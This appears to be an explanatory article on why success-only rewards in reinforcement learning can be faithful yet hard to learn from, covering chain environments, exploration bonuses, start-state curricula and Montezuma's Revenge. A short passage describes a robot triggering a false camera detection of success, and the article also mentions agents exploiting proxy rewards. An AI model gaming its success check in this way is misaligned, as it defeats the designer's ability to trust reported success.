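# Why sparse success-only rewards can be correct and still fail to train agents

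## Success-only rewards, fidelity and how an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Engineers have used it to train programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and to improve language models. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually shifts toward actions that bring higher rewards. The designer of the training chooses the reward, and one of the simplest choices is to give 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. Such a reward can match the designer's aim exactly, but an agent that never completes the task receives only zeros and has nothing to learn from.

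Take a household robot whose job is to put a mug on a kitchen shelf. At each time step the robot is in some *state*, meaning the position of its arm, the mug and anything else that matters, and it takes an *action*, say a small movement of the motors. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a set of probabilities written π(a|s). One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*, and the record of what happened in it is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

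$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, while at γ = 0.99 a reward on the 60th step counts about 0.55 times as much as the same reward on the first. The objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over randomness in the environment and in the agent's own choices.

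### How a reward changes behaviour

The robot learns only from rewards, since nobody shows it the right action. It can use them to improve its policy in two main ways.

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. The policy is typically a neural network with parameters θ, and after an episode the algorithm makes this change for each action the agent took:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

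The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. The step size α sets how far to move, and the baseline *b* is usually the average return of recent attempts. Actions from a better-than-average episode therefore become more likely, and actions from a worse one become less likely. If every episode has the same return, G − b is zero and the parameters don't change.

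A value-based method instead keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The best-known version, Q-learning, updates the estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right]$$

Here *s′* is the next state and *b* runs over the actions available there. The update moves the old estimate part of the way toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If all the estimates start at zero and every reward is zero, the estimates stay at zero and give the robot no basis for choosing one movement over another.

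### Success-only, sparse and dense

For the mug, a *success-only* reward is 1 when the mug stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. (Some designers use 0 for success and −1 for every step before it.) A *sparse* reward takes the same value almost everywhere, so the agent can't use most of its experience to distinguish good actions from bad. The success-only reward is usually sparse, but a reward can be sparse without being success-only, for example if the designer adds 0.2 for the first time the gripper closes on the mug. A *dense* reward varies at most steps, usually with some measure of progress, such as minus the distance in metres between the mug and its place on the shelf, given at every step.

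In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) measure sparsity by reward density, the share of possible transitions between states whose reward is above the base level, but they find that it is a poor guide to difficulty. In a small grid world with 101 transitions, three of them rewarded, they removed up to four unrewarded transitions. This raised the density, yet an agent moving at random for 200,000 steps reached the exit less often. Difficulty depends on whether the agent reaches the rewarded transitions, which density does not measure.

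Researchers who automate reward design mostly expect success-only rewards to perform worse than dense ones. *RDA* (2026) trains agents on the 1-or-0 reward as a lower bound on performance, alongside dense rewards that experts wrote by hand. *$R^2E$* (2026) also includes a success-only baseline on simulated robotics tasks.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the reward's ranking of behaviours matches the designer's. For cases where the designer and the learning agent are different parties, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes this exact by requiring that the designer prefer one policy to another if and only if the reward ranks it higher.

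In practice the match is a matter of degree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure it by taking pairs of trajectories, asking a person which of each pair is better, and checking whether the returns agree. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where P counts the pairs on which person and reward agree, Q the pairs they order oppositely, X₀ the pairs tied only under the reward and Y₀ the pairs tied only for the person. It runs from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (full agreement).

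Suppose the mug robot makes four attempts of 100 steps each, with no discounting:

| Attempt | Success-only return | Distance return |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the mug round the shelf's edge and sets it down | 1 | −24 |
| Does the same faster, knocking over a glass | 1 | −20 |
| Presses the mug against the underside of the shelf, 5 cm from its place | 0 | −14 |
| Never moves | 0 | −100 |

A designer who cares only about where the mug ends up prefers either of the first two attempts to either of the last two, and is otherwise indifferent. The success-only reward ranks all four of those pairs the same way and scores 1. The distance reward ranks the robot stuck under the shelf highest, gets two pairs right and two wrong, and scores 0. The numbers are invented, and a careful designer would write something better than raw distance, but the problem is real. Distance is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in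 for success, and a behaviour can do well on the proxy without succeeding.

When a success-only reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, a policy's expected return is its probability of success. Ranking policies by return is then the same as ranking them by how often they succeed. If the designer would rank them by that alone, the reward has no fidelity error.

That is a strong assumption. The reward contains no information about how the agent succeeds or what side effects it causes unless the designer includes them in the definition of success. A designer who minds the broken glass prefers the first attempt to the second, but the reward scores them equally, so the coefficient drops to 0.89. The reward misses this preference but does not reverse it. Redefining success as "mug on the shelf and nothing broken" fixes the problem, but only for the side effects the designer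 thought of.

An undiscounted success-only reward gives an agent no reason to prefer a quick success to a slow one. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* includes an exercise about a robot that receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for escaping a maze and stops improving. Once the robot always escapes eventually, its return is the same however long it takes. Discounting rewards speed, but the trade-off it sets between speed and reliability may not be the one the designer wants. At γ = 0.99, a policy that succeeds on step 20 in 70% of attempts has an expected return of 0.58, while a policy that always succeeds on step 60 has 0.55. A designer who wanted reliability would prefer the second policy.

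All of this also depends on detecting success correctly. If a camera is used to check whether the mug is on the shelf, and the robot can trigger a false detection by holding the mug in front of the lens, then the robot is actually rewarded for getting the mug detected, which is another proxy for putting it on the shelf.

Still, a dense reward has to meet many more conditions than these. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners to tune the eight weights of a dense reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Five of them saw only the returns that their weights gave to sample trajectories, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of test runs on average. For the six who also saw the alignment score, the average was 63%. The study is tiny, but the practitioners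 had advanced degrees in the field and adjusted the weights more than forty times on average.

### The best policy and the trained policy

A reward's fidelity determines which policy is best under it, but an agent trained on that reward can end up with a very different policy. The mug robot's reward is perfectly faithful, yet the robot is stuck with all its estimates at zero.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this gap into a formal problem by treating the designer's utility and the agent's reward as different objects. They call the utility *fitness*, by analogy with evolution, which "designed" animals to enjoy food and play although what counts in the end is offspring. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole history *h*. The optimal reward is whichever one leads this particular agent to the highest fitness, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues write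 in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Agent A learns with each candidate reward *r* in its available set, in environments E drawn from the distribution P. F scores the resulting histories, and the optimal reward is the one with the highest average score. The candidates include the direct translation of fitness into reward, so the optimal reward does at least as well as that translation and may do better.

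In a 2009 experiment, Singh, Lewis and Barto tested 3,240 rewards for a Q-learning agent that lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so in effect it penalized thirst by 0.04. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based one also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and under some other rewards the agent avoided thirst but ate too rarely.

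In the same experiment, a reward that was positive for eating and zero for everything else did very badly. Replacing the zero with a negative value worked much better, although both rewards favour the same behaviour. The researchers suggest that when most steps bring a negative reward, initial estimates near zero are optimistic, so actions the agent hasn't tried look better than those it has. Two rewards can therefore represent the same goal equally faithfully but differ greatly in how well an agent learns from them.

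Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a reward different from the designer's can help by making up for the agent's limits. In one test, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors, and the designer's reward was 1 per worm. Finding a worm could require planning eight steps ahead. When the bird could plan that far ahead, it did as well as possible with the designer's reward alone. When it couldn't, it did better with an added bonus for actions it had not taken recently, which made it search systematically. In some cases the bonus helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

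The effect was much larger when the bird could see a worm only from the same square. With the designer's reward, it ate about 0.0000086 worms per step, roughly 1/700 of what a bird moving at random ate (0.0060). With the best reward that Sorg and colleagues found, which put most of its weight on the novelty bonus, it ate 0.0745. An agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate 0.1153. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a substitute reward, and the result of the planning test is consistent with that.

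### What to achieve, and how

Sutton and Barto's textbook seems to give the opposite advice. It says the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it may find ways to capture pieces and still lose the game. A designer who knows something useful about method should build it into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates.

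Barto co-wrote both the advice and the 2009 paper, and a later chapter of the textbook accepts that an agent's goal should sometimes differ from its designer's. The two are compatible because they address different questions. The advice is meant to keep the reward faithful to what the designer wants. The optimal reward problem is about the outcome of training, and its guarantee comes from a search in which the researchers ran thousands of candidate rewards through whole simulated lifetimes and judged each one by the designer's true objective. Someone who writes a single progress reward by hand because it seems sensible has departed from the true objective without doing that search, and so gets no guarantee. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) starts from the same worry but treats the designer as the one with limits.

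The case for departing from a success-only reward therefore depends on what is stopping the agent, and there are two quite different obstacles.

One is reaching a first success. Until the agent completes the task once, a success-only reward is constant, so neither update rule above can use it to tell better actions from worse ones. The wait can grow exponentially with the number of exact actions the task requires. The severity of the problem depends on the *initial success rate*, which is how often the policy completes the task before reward training begins. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video-generating models to solve puzzles with a 1-or-0 reward. This reward was enough on mazes, which the starting model already solved fairly often. It provided little useful signal on Sokoban (pushing boxes to target squares) and FlowFree, where the starting rate was near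 zero. *T1* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that work through long tasks in a computer terminal, where all failed attempts scored zero, even those that had met some of the task's requirements.

The other obstacle is *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier actions were responsible for a success. In the simplest form of Q-learning, the first success raises only the estimate for the last action, from 0 to 0.5 if α is 0.5. On the next success along the same path, with γ = 0.9, the estimate for the action before it rises to 0.225. Credit moves back one action per success, so on a path of 60 actions the robot needs 60 successes before the estimate for its first movement changes. Replaying stored episodes speeds this up. The basic policy-gradient rule has a different weakness, because it reinforces every action in a successful episode, including the pointless ones.

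Molinghen and Lenaerts isolated the effect of delay in a cooperative grid game where agents have to block laser beams for one another. They used *shaping*, which adds rewards for progress to speed up learning. Their added reward, given for crossing each beam, left the best policy unchanged. They tested five versions, with delays of zero to four steps between the crossing and the reward, and kept the reward density the same in all of them. The sooner the reward followed the crossing, the better the policies the agents learned.

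## A chain of exact actions with one reward at the end

The wait for a first success is easiest to calculate in a toy environment called a chain, or combination lock. It has N states in a row and two actions in each state. The correct action moves the agent to the next state, and the wrong one ends the episode with a reward of 0. In the last state, the correct action gives a reward of 1. The correct action varies from state to state, and the agent doesn't know it in advance. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) cites versions of this example going back to 1992.

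An agent that chooses at random completes the chain with probability 2^−N, which is one episode in 1,024 at N = 10 and about one in a million at N = 20. In *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) use this to show that the agent fails 2^N − 1 times on average before it first succeeds. A fast simulator can still reach a first success quickly at N = 20, because a random episode lasts only about two steps. At N = 50, though, a simulator running a million episodes a second would need about 36 years.

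### The policy gradient on the chain

Suppose the policy has one parameter θᵢ for each state and takes the correct action there with probability pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵢ)). The expected return J is the probability of getting every choice right:

$$J = p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_N$$

Changing θᵢ affects only the factor pᵢ, whose derivative is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). So

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{J}{p_i}\;p_i(1-p_i) = J\,(1-p_i)$$

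Each component of the gradient is the success probability times (1 − pᵢ). If the agent starts by acting at random and N = 20, each component is 2^−20 × ½, or about 5 in 10 million. With a step size of 1 and the exact gradient at every update, the agent needs roughly 240,000 updates before it succeeds half the time. At N = 40 it needs more than 100 billion.

A real agent has to estimate the gradient from episodes. Under the update rule from the previous section, with a baseline of zero, a failed episode changes nothing. The first success, after about a million episodes, adds 0.5 to every parameter (again with a step size of 1). This raises each pᵢ from 0.5 to 0.62 and the success rate to about 1 in 13,000. The next success raises the rate to about 1 in 1,000, so almost all the episodes needed for training come before the first success.

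*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a more general result for a chain of H + 2 states. The exact gradient is exponentially small in H, and so are the higher derivatives up to an order of about H/log H, so using curvature as well doesn't help the optimizer. Because a tiny gradient is also the usual sign that training has converged, an algorithm that stops when the gradient is small would stop at the random starting policy.

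*MADE* (2021) uses exact gradients on the same kind of chain, so sampling luck doesn't affect the comparison. Its method adds a term to the objective that favours parts of the environment the policy has rarely visited. With that term, the policy quickly became optimal and seemed to do better than with two other terms that only encourage more random actions.

### Q-learning on the chain

If Q-learning starts with all its estimates at zero, every update target on the chain is also zero. As *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) points out for a similar lock, no estimate changes until the agent happens to take the whole correct sequence. Until then all actions are tied, so an agent that breaks ties at random acts at random.

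After the first success, the agent has learned the right action in state 20 but still has to reach that state by luck, which takes another 2^19 episodes on average. It then learns the right action in state 19, which it reaches after about 2^18 more episodes. The wait keeps halving with each earlier state, so the total is about 2.1 million episodes, half of them before the first success.

### A flat landscape

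For a long chain, small changes to a random policy's parameters barely change the expected return. The return rises steeply only in a region far from those parameters.

On the flat part, an agent's behaviour depends partly on the reward the designer assigns to failure. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, a failure leaves the parameters unchanged. The same happens when a language model samples a group of answers to one question and all of them are wrong. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a chain that instead gives −1 for a wrong action and 0 for reaching the end. These rewards rank behaviours the same way and have the same expected gradient, but every failure changes the parameters.

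If the agent makes its mistake in state 5 and the baseline is zero, the update correctly raises θ₅ by 0.5 but also lowers θ₁ through θ₄ by 0.5 each, which discourages four correct actions. Over many episodes these changes nearly cancel, leaving the same average of 5 in 10 million. For θ₁, it takes about a trillion episodes for that average to equal its standard error, compared with about a million under the 1-or-0 coding. A baseline of −1 removes the difference between the two codings, but practical algorithms learn their baselines and never get them exactly right.

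When the slope is negligible and some noise remains, the parameters follow a random walk. Morere, Francis and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration*, demonstrate this on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They used a sparse reward and a policy with only two parameters so they could plot the landscape. Over 1,000 updates, five runs that started on the flat part wandered, while runs that started on a slope converged.

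Wandering gets less promising as the number of parameters grows. If a random walk in d ≥ 3 dimensions starts at distance R from the centre of a target region of radius r, the probability that it ever gets there is

$$\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^{d-2}$$

With 20 parameters and a starting distance of twice the radius, the formula gives 1 in 262,144. It assumes the noise is equally strong in all directions, which is unlikely for a real policy, so the number is only a rough guide.

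### Whether the agent can tell where it is

The reward may not be solely to blame, because both learners above waste useful information. A failed episode contains no reward, but it still contains the states the agent visited and the action that ended the attempt.

Suppose the agent can recognise each state, remembers which actions have ended an episode there, and never repeats them. The chain contains only N wrong actions, so the agent can fail at most N times. The reward is the same as before and does not affect the search until the agent reaches the end. At N = 20, this agent succeeds by the 21st episode at the latest, whereas the random agent took a million episodes.

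Moerland and colleagues call random play *undirected* exploration, and contrast it with *directed* exploration, which uses what the agent does and doesn't know. In one of their examples, two actions have estimated values of 0 and 2. An undirected rule picks the lower-valued action equally often whether the agent has tried it a thousand times or hardly at all. Thompson sampling, a directed method, draws a plausible value for each action based on the agent's uncertainty, then takes the action with the highest draw. It picks the lower-valued action 8% of the time when both estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and 35% of the time when the standard deviation of the lower estimate is 5.

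The one-try rule works because the chain has no randomness. In general, an agent has to try each action several times, and a common approach is optimism, which means treating a little-tried action as valuable until the data show otherwise. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use the lock to compare optimism with uniformly random choices. Random choices need on the order of 2^H episodes on a lock of length H, while optimistic algorithms need a number polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. The difference comes from the exploration method, not the update rule. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, list Q-learning as exponential when it explores by occasional random actions and as polynomial when it explores optimistically.

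In a version of the chain that works like a password, the agent always makes all N choices, gets the same observations whatever it does, and learns only at the end whether the whole sequence was right. The length must be fixed because, if a wrong choice ended the attempt at once, an agent that could count its steps would know where it had gone wrong. Each failure rules out only one of the 2^N sequences. The best the agent can do is avoid repeating sequences, which only halves the average number of attempts it needs.

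| N | Random play, average episodes | States recognisable, at most | Password, average with no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | about 512 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 21 | about 524,000 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 41 | about 550 billion |

Better exploration won't help in the password case, so the agent needs information from another source. A reward for each correct character would provide it and bring the search back to at most N + 1 attempts, but whoever gives that reward must be able to check each character separately. On the recognisable chain, the agent could succeed without this extra feedback.

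Many published chains make the same action correct in every state. This makes them easier for neural networks, which tend to carry over what they do in one state to the others. A policy that takes the correct action with probability 0.9 in every state completes 20 steps in 12% of attempts. When Moerland and colleagues tried this version, an agent that explored only through occasional random actions solved it. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) therefore argues for randomizing which action is correct in each state, which restores the exponential difficulty.

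### Learning to recognise states

Most real tasks fall between the recognisable chain and the password. A robot's camera never produces the same image twice, so a table of visited states would be useless. But the images still contain enough information to locate the robot, and the agent has to learn to recognise its situation while it explores.

Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) built a lock to test this in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*. It has 100 steps and ten actions per step, so random play succeeds with probability 10^−100. At each step the agent can be in either of two good states, which usually have different correct actions, and a correct action leads at random to one of the next step's two good states. An agent therefore cannot succeed reliably by memorizing a single sequence. It sees only a noisy vector that mixes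 the state and time step together.

Their algorithm, HOMER, works through the lock one step at a time:

1. It uses the policies it has already learned to reach the current depth, takes a random action and records what follows.
2. It makes fake transitions by swapping in the outcome of a different attempt, and trains a classifier to tell real from fake. The classifier has to sort observations into a small number of groups, and observations from the same hidden state end up together.
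3. For each group, it trains a policy to reach that group, using an internal reward of 1 for getting there. These policies are the starting point for the next depth.

HOMER trains on the task's own reward only after it can reach every part of the lock. It solved every length that Misra and colleagues tried, including 100, where it made one grouping error over the 100 steps. They also prove that the number of episodes HOMER needs grows polynomially with the number of hidden states, the number of actions and the length. The guarantee requires that each observation comes from only one hidden state, that the agent can reach each state with reasonable probability, and that the models are flexible enough to represent the grouping.

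The bound also depends on the logarithm of the number of groupings the algorithm has to consider. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, constructs a lock where that logarithm grows exponentially with the lock's length. Observations almost never repeat and have no pattern that the agent could learn in time, so it can only guess sequences and check the reward. The lock is in effect a password again, even though each observation determines the hidden state. The difficulty therefore depends on whether the agent can learn to recognise states from a realistic amount of data.

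### Step rewards that point the wrong way

HOMER's lock also gives the agent a reward of 0.1 half the time when it leaves the correct path, so mistakes bring slightly more reward than anything else it is likely to find. Misra and colleagues gave the other algorithms up to ten million episodes. PPO and A2C, two standard policy-gradient algorithms, failed at every length above 3. With an added bonus for unfamiliar observations, they solved length 25 but not 50.

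Misra and colleagues say that PPO and A2C got stuck collecting the small reward for mistakes. The failures on short locks can't be fully explained by how rare success is, because an agent that kept playing at random would open a five-step lock about 100 times in ten million episodes.

Agarwal and colleagues made the misleading reward denser. In their version, the agent's first action takes it into one of two locks, and nine of the ten actions at each step lead to a dead end. Each correct step gives a reward of −1/H, where H is the length of the lock, and moving to the dead end gives 0. One lock ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. The best policy under this reward is still the right one, because a full run through the better lock scores about 4. But at H = 15, an agent that gets 14 steps right and then makes a mistake scores about −0.93, while one that fails immediately scores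 0.

The table gives the share of 20 runs in which each algorithm succeeded:

| Algorithm | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PPO with a bonus for unfamiliar observations | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| PC-PG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

PPO alone learned to head for the dead end. With an exploration bonus, it usually got through one of the locks but then stopped looking for the other, so it found the larger reward only about half the time. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, PC-PG, keeps its earlier policies and uses them to return to places it has already reached, with a bonus for going somewhere new. The agent's input identified the lock, the state and the time step, so recognizing where it was wasn't an obstacle.

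PPO failed in the same way on a version of Mountain Car that gives a reward of 100 at the top of the hill and a small penalty for each use of the engine. It learned to leave the engine off. On both tasks, the step rewards clearly steered PPO in the wrong direction. If those rewards had been zero, it would at least have kept trying random actions.

### Starting near the end

Changing where episodes begin can also shorten the search. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, tried this on the blind cliff walk, the chain from the beginning of this section with a cliff added. They assumed the agent couldn't generalise from one state to another, and gave it a recording of one successful walk.

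Training begins one step from the end, where a single correct action earns the reward and a random agent succeeds half the time. Once the agent has learned that step, episodes begin one state earlier. It again has only one new choice to learn, because it already knows the rest of the way. This is a *start-state curriculum*, which begins episodes close to success and moves the start back as the agent improves. There are N starting points, and each takes on the order of N steps of practice, so the total grows as N² instead of 2^N. Salimans and Chen measured how many steps a standard policy-gradient learner needed to reach 95% success, over 20 random seeds, and found this quadratic growth. Without the curriculum the cost was exponential. (They went on to use the method on the game Montezuma's Revenge.)

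This helps because it makes the gradient much larger. If episodes on the 20-state chain begin in a uniformly random state, the gradient component for the last state's parameter is about 1/20 × ½ = 0.025, roughly 50,000 times larger than when every episode begins at the first state, even though the reward is the same. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* likewise attributes the failure of policy gradients on the chain to starting states that cover too little of it.

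The curriculum requires someone to supply states close to success, since an agent that has never succeeded can't find them itself. The environment also has to allow episodes to begin in those states, which is easy in most simulators but often hard with a physical robot.

Good starting states don't guarantee success. In Li's lock, the agent can begin at any depth, from a mix of states that covers everything it could reach, and learning still takes exponentially many episodes. From any start in the second half, the final reward is ½ or 0 with equal probability whatever the agent does, so it learns nothing by practising there. From a start in the first half, the rewards differ only if the agent guesses all the remaining actions that matter, including those in the second half. Li designed this lock as a worst case. The blind cliff walk is much easier, because a correct action near the end is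 rewarded straight away.

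## Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1980s Atari game in which the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid full of traps and locked doors. Its first room resembles the chain in the previous section. The explorer starts on a high platform and must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull, and climb a third ladder to reach a key. The player earns 100 points for the key but none before reaching it, and loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull.

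Salimans and Chen write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of these five steps, and estimate that random play earns about one reward every half a million timesteps. At the usual four frames per timestep and 60 frames per second, that is about nine hours of play.

The game score is sparse, but it isn't strictly a success-only reward, because it also rises when the player collects keys, diamonds and other items along the way. The first level alone has 24 rooms.

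A simulator can run nine hours of play quickly, so the first key can't be the whole difficulty. DQN, which in 2015 learned many Atari games from the screen by combining Q-learning with a neural network, scored zero on this one (Carlson, 2026, *TopoExplore*). Later programs scored some points, but *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard algorithms scored 2,500 or less with up to 22 billion frames of experience and never finished level 1. Random play would have earned points about 11,000 times in that many frames. But each reward after the key requires another long chain of actions, often hundreds of precise ones.

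### Bonuses for new places

A common remedy is to reward the agent for going somewhere new. The reward at each step becomes

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t$$

where $r^e$ is the game's own reward, $r^i$ is a novelty bonus that the training program computes, and β sets the weight of the bonus.

The simplest bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. For N visits, it might be 1/√N, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Raw counts don't work on images because almost every screen differs from the others in some pixel. Count-based methods for Atari therefore fit a statistical model to the screens seen so far and convert its estimate of how familiar a screen is into a "pseudo-count". In the comparison that Salimans and Chen compiled, a 2016 version of this idea scored 6,600 and a 2017 successor scored about 3,700.

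Random network distillation (RND), from 2018, computes a bonus without counts. It trains one neural network to predict the output of another, whose random weights never change, on the screens the agent sees. The predictions are good on familiar screens and poor on new ones, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) lists RND's score as 8,152. Ecoffet and colleagues report that by early 2019 the best bonus methods averaged around 11,500, and that one of them finished level 1 in 10% of its runs.

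All these methods change only the reward. The agent still starts every game at the beginning and needs no special access to the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. The new reward matches the designer's goal less closely, because the designer wants points and the agent is partly learning to see new screens. That's usually tolerable because the bonus shrinks as places become familiar, and the game score then makes up most of the reward.

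It stops being tolerable if something never becomes familiar. The standard example is a television showing static. No model can predict the next frame, so an agent whose bonus is prediction error may stand in front of the television forever. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward improvement in prediction instead. One model predicts the next observation, and a second model estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the difference:

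$$r^{i}_t = \text{expected log error before the update} - \text{log error now}$$

If an update halves the error on some part of the game, the bonus there is log 2, or about 0.69. On static, the error doesn't change, so the bonus is about zero.

On Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues found that an agent with this learning-progress bonus reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. The bonus decayed until the agent entered an unfamiliar region at around 20 million steps, then jumped. It isn't obvious why the method does well here, since the game is deterministic and has little noise to ignore. In their noise-free version of Mountain Car, four of the six other methods covered more of the state space than the learning-progress agent, which covered the most once noise was added. The Montezuma's Revenge results concern how soon an agent scores, and an early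 lead in this game is weak evidence of how far it will eventually get.

Ecoffet and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why agents with exploration bonuses stall, the first of which they call *detachment*. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and explores half of the west one, using up the bonus along the way. It then wanders by chance into the east maze, where bonus is plentiful, and explores it completely. The unexplored half of the west maze still has bonus, but the path to it has none left, and the network has probably forgotten the way.

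The second is *derailment*. The agent has to get back to a distant place before it can explore beyond it, but most algorithms explore by adding random actions throughout the episode, and these can throw the agent off course on the way back. If the way back takes 200 exact actions, the agent randomizes 5% of them, and every random action is fatal, it arrives about once in 28,000 attempts. Even if it randomizes only 1%, it arrives just 13% of the time.

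### Recordings of people playing

Another approach is to have the agent learn partly by imitation, so that it doesn't have to find its own examples of success. One program added human play to DQN and scored about 4,700. A larger successor, Ape-X DQfD, used a more elaborate form of Q-learning and was also trained to make the recorded human actions more likely. It scored 29,384. A third program learned to reach the same states as the players in YouTube videos and scored 41,098. These methods add to the data or the training objective, and need recordings but no control over where the game starts.

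Salimans and Chen went the other way. They used a single recording, made no attempt to imitate it, and took from it only places to start. Both were novices, so they recorded the game with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. About 15 minutes of play gave them 71,500 points. (Experts report more than ten times that without tools.)

The curriculum is the same as in the blind cliff walk. In the first room, the agent starts right in front of the key, where one jump earns the points. Once it makes that jump reliably, its starting point moves back to halfway up the third ladder, then to the far side of the skull, then to the rope, and eventually to the game's normal start.

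In the full version, 1,024 copies of the game run in parallel. Each copy starts from a saved emulator state chosen at random from a short window before the current reset point. The policy network has a short-term memory, so the program first runs it through the preceding part of the recording without training on it. The agent then plays for points. An episode counts as a success if the agent scores at least as much from there as the recording did. When at least 20% of episodes succeed, the reset point moves a little earlier, and training ends when it reaches the start of the game.

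An earlier project had also started Atari games from recorded states, but without working backwards. Salimans and Chen found that moving the start backwards gradually was vital for getting any benefit from the recording. They also tried moving it on a fixed timetable, but on a game this hard, the timing had to depend on how well the agent was doing.

The trained agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the recording. It picked up extra diamonds and at one point took a different route because a key had reappeared, which neither researcher knew could happen. An agent that only copied the recording could not have found that route. The agent learned from the game's own score throughout, so the method changed its starting point but not the reward.

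Training with Salimans and Chen's method took 128 graphics processors two weeks and about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of continuous play. They had the resources for only one such run, so they couldn't tell how consistent the method was. The method also needs an emulator that can restore any saved state.

The agent was also fragile. In a common test called *sticky actions*, the previous action has a 25% chance of being repeated at each frame, regardless of what the agent chooses. This lowered the average score to about 10,000. Replacing 1% of the actions with random ones lowered it to 8,400. The researchers found informally that such disturbances also hurt human players, though less. The curriculum worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. The agent rarely arrives at exactly the state it practised from, so it has to treat similar states alike, which may have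 been harder with those games' graphics.

### Go-Explore

The curriculum relies on a person to make the first discovery. Ecoffet and colleagues, then at Uber AI Labs, replaced the person with a search. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, which they call cells, along with a way to reach each one. It starts with only the opening screen in the archive and repeats these steps:

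1. Choose a cell, favouring those it has rarely visited or that recently led to something new. No cell's probability ever falls to zero.
2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way. The easiest method is to restore the emulator's saved state.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to an old cell if the new one is better.

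The archive addresses detachment by keeping a record of unexplored frontiers. Exact return addresses derailment because the agent starts taking random actions only after it has arrived. The first step toward the key might be a cell at the lower end of the rope. Once that cell is in the archive, the agent no longer has to get down the rope by luck.

This is much like the agent on the recognisable chain that remembered which actions had failed, and it also needs a way to tell states apart. Ecoffet and colleagues used a crude one: they shrank each screen to an 11 × 8 greyscale image with eight levels of brightness, and treated two screens as the same cell if the small images matched. The archive fills with near-duplicates if the cells are too fine, but if they are too coarse, the search may discard a screen that differs in an important way, such as one where the agent has the key.

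The search produces only a route, which is of little use if the game responds differently next time. A second phase uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with randomness. Training starts near the end of a demonstration and works backwards, as in Salimans and Chen's curriculum.

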